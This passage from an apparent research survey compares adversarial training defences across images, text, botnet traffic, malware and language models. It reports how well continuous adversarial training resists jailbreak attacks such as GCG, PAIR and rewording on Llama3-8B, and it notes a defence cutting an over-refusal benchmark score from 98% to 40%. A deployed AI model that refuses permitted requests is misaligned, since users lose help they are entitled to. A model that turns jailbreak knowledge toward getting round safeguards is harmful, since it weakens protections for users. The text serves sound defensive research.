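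CAT did worse on Llama3-8B, another open model. It reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 90% to 82.5%, and it did not reduce PAIR's success rate (67.5% without a defence, 70.0% with CAT). A published model trained with latent adversarial training, which changes the hidden layers instead of the embeddings, did better, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of the requests. This contradicts the claim in *MixAT* that earlier defences all remained above 50%. MixAT's side effects were also worse on this model, where it reduced the XSTest score from 98% to 40%.

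Newer work still starts from continuous training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes it as the recent answer to the heavy computation that discrete adversarial prompts require. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified model to explain why training on altered embeddings can protect against attacks on the original input. The model's inputs are vectors of real numbers, which a linear map turns into embeddings, so the analysis leaves out the gaps between tokens that make this protection surprising.

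*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites another theoretical result, found by Fu and colleagues in 2025, that training on attacks of a certain length protects against quadratically longer attacks. This suggests that training examples need not match later attacks in every respect. But the result concerns attacks of the same kind, and CAT's main weakness is against a different kind.

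### How far training covered the later attacks

The CatBoost model had no defence, so its results concern only testing. For the defended models, the table shows whether the training examples were valid and whether training on them protected against the later attack.

| Training examples | Valid? | Later attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images found by LS-PGA | Yes | Stronger gradient attack | 30% accuracy instead of the reported 80% |
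| Misspelled text | No | Word replacement | About a third to a half of what realistic training gives |
| Botnet records from PGD | No | FENCE | As good as realistic training |
| Malware features from MoEvA2 | They satisfy the known rules, but may not match a real file | AIMED | None |
| Changed embeddings (CAT) | No | GCG | Strong |
| Changed embeddings (CAT) | No | Rewording | Weak to moderate |

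Training on valid inputs does not predict whether a defence works. The thermometer model trained on real images within the correct limit and still failed, because its training attack found only the easier adversarial examples. Most of Al-Dujaili and colleagues' malware detectors also trained on valid vectors and failed against other attacks. The botnet models trained on impossible records but withstood the one realistic attack they faced.

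The examples protected a model when they made large enough changes to the features that the later attack exploited. It is difficult to know in advance whether they will do so. The cosine similarity and aggressiveness measures need realistic examples for comparison, so a defender must run a realistic attack anyway to use them.

That attack can also supply training examples, often in an acceptable amount of time. For text and botnet traffic, the realistic attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study took only about four to eight times as long as the unrealistic ones. For malware, AIMED took 45 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds. Even so, generating the 1,500 examples that raised accuracy from 76.3% to 95.2% would take only about 19 hours if done one at a time, and testing the undefended model on the 1,069 malware files it detected correctly would take about 13 hours. However, the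 95.2% was measured with the same attack that supplied the training examples, so accuracy could be lower under a different realistic attack.
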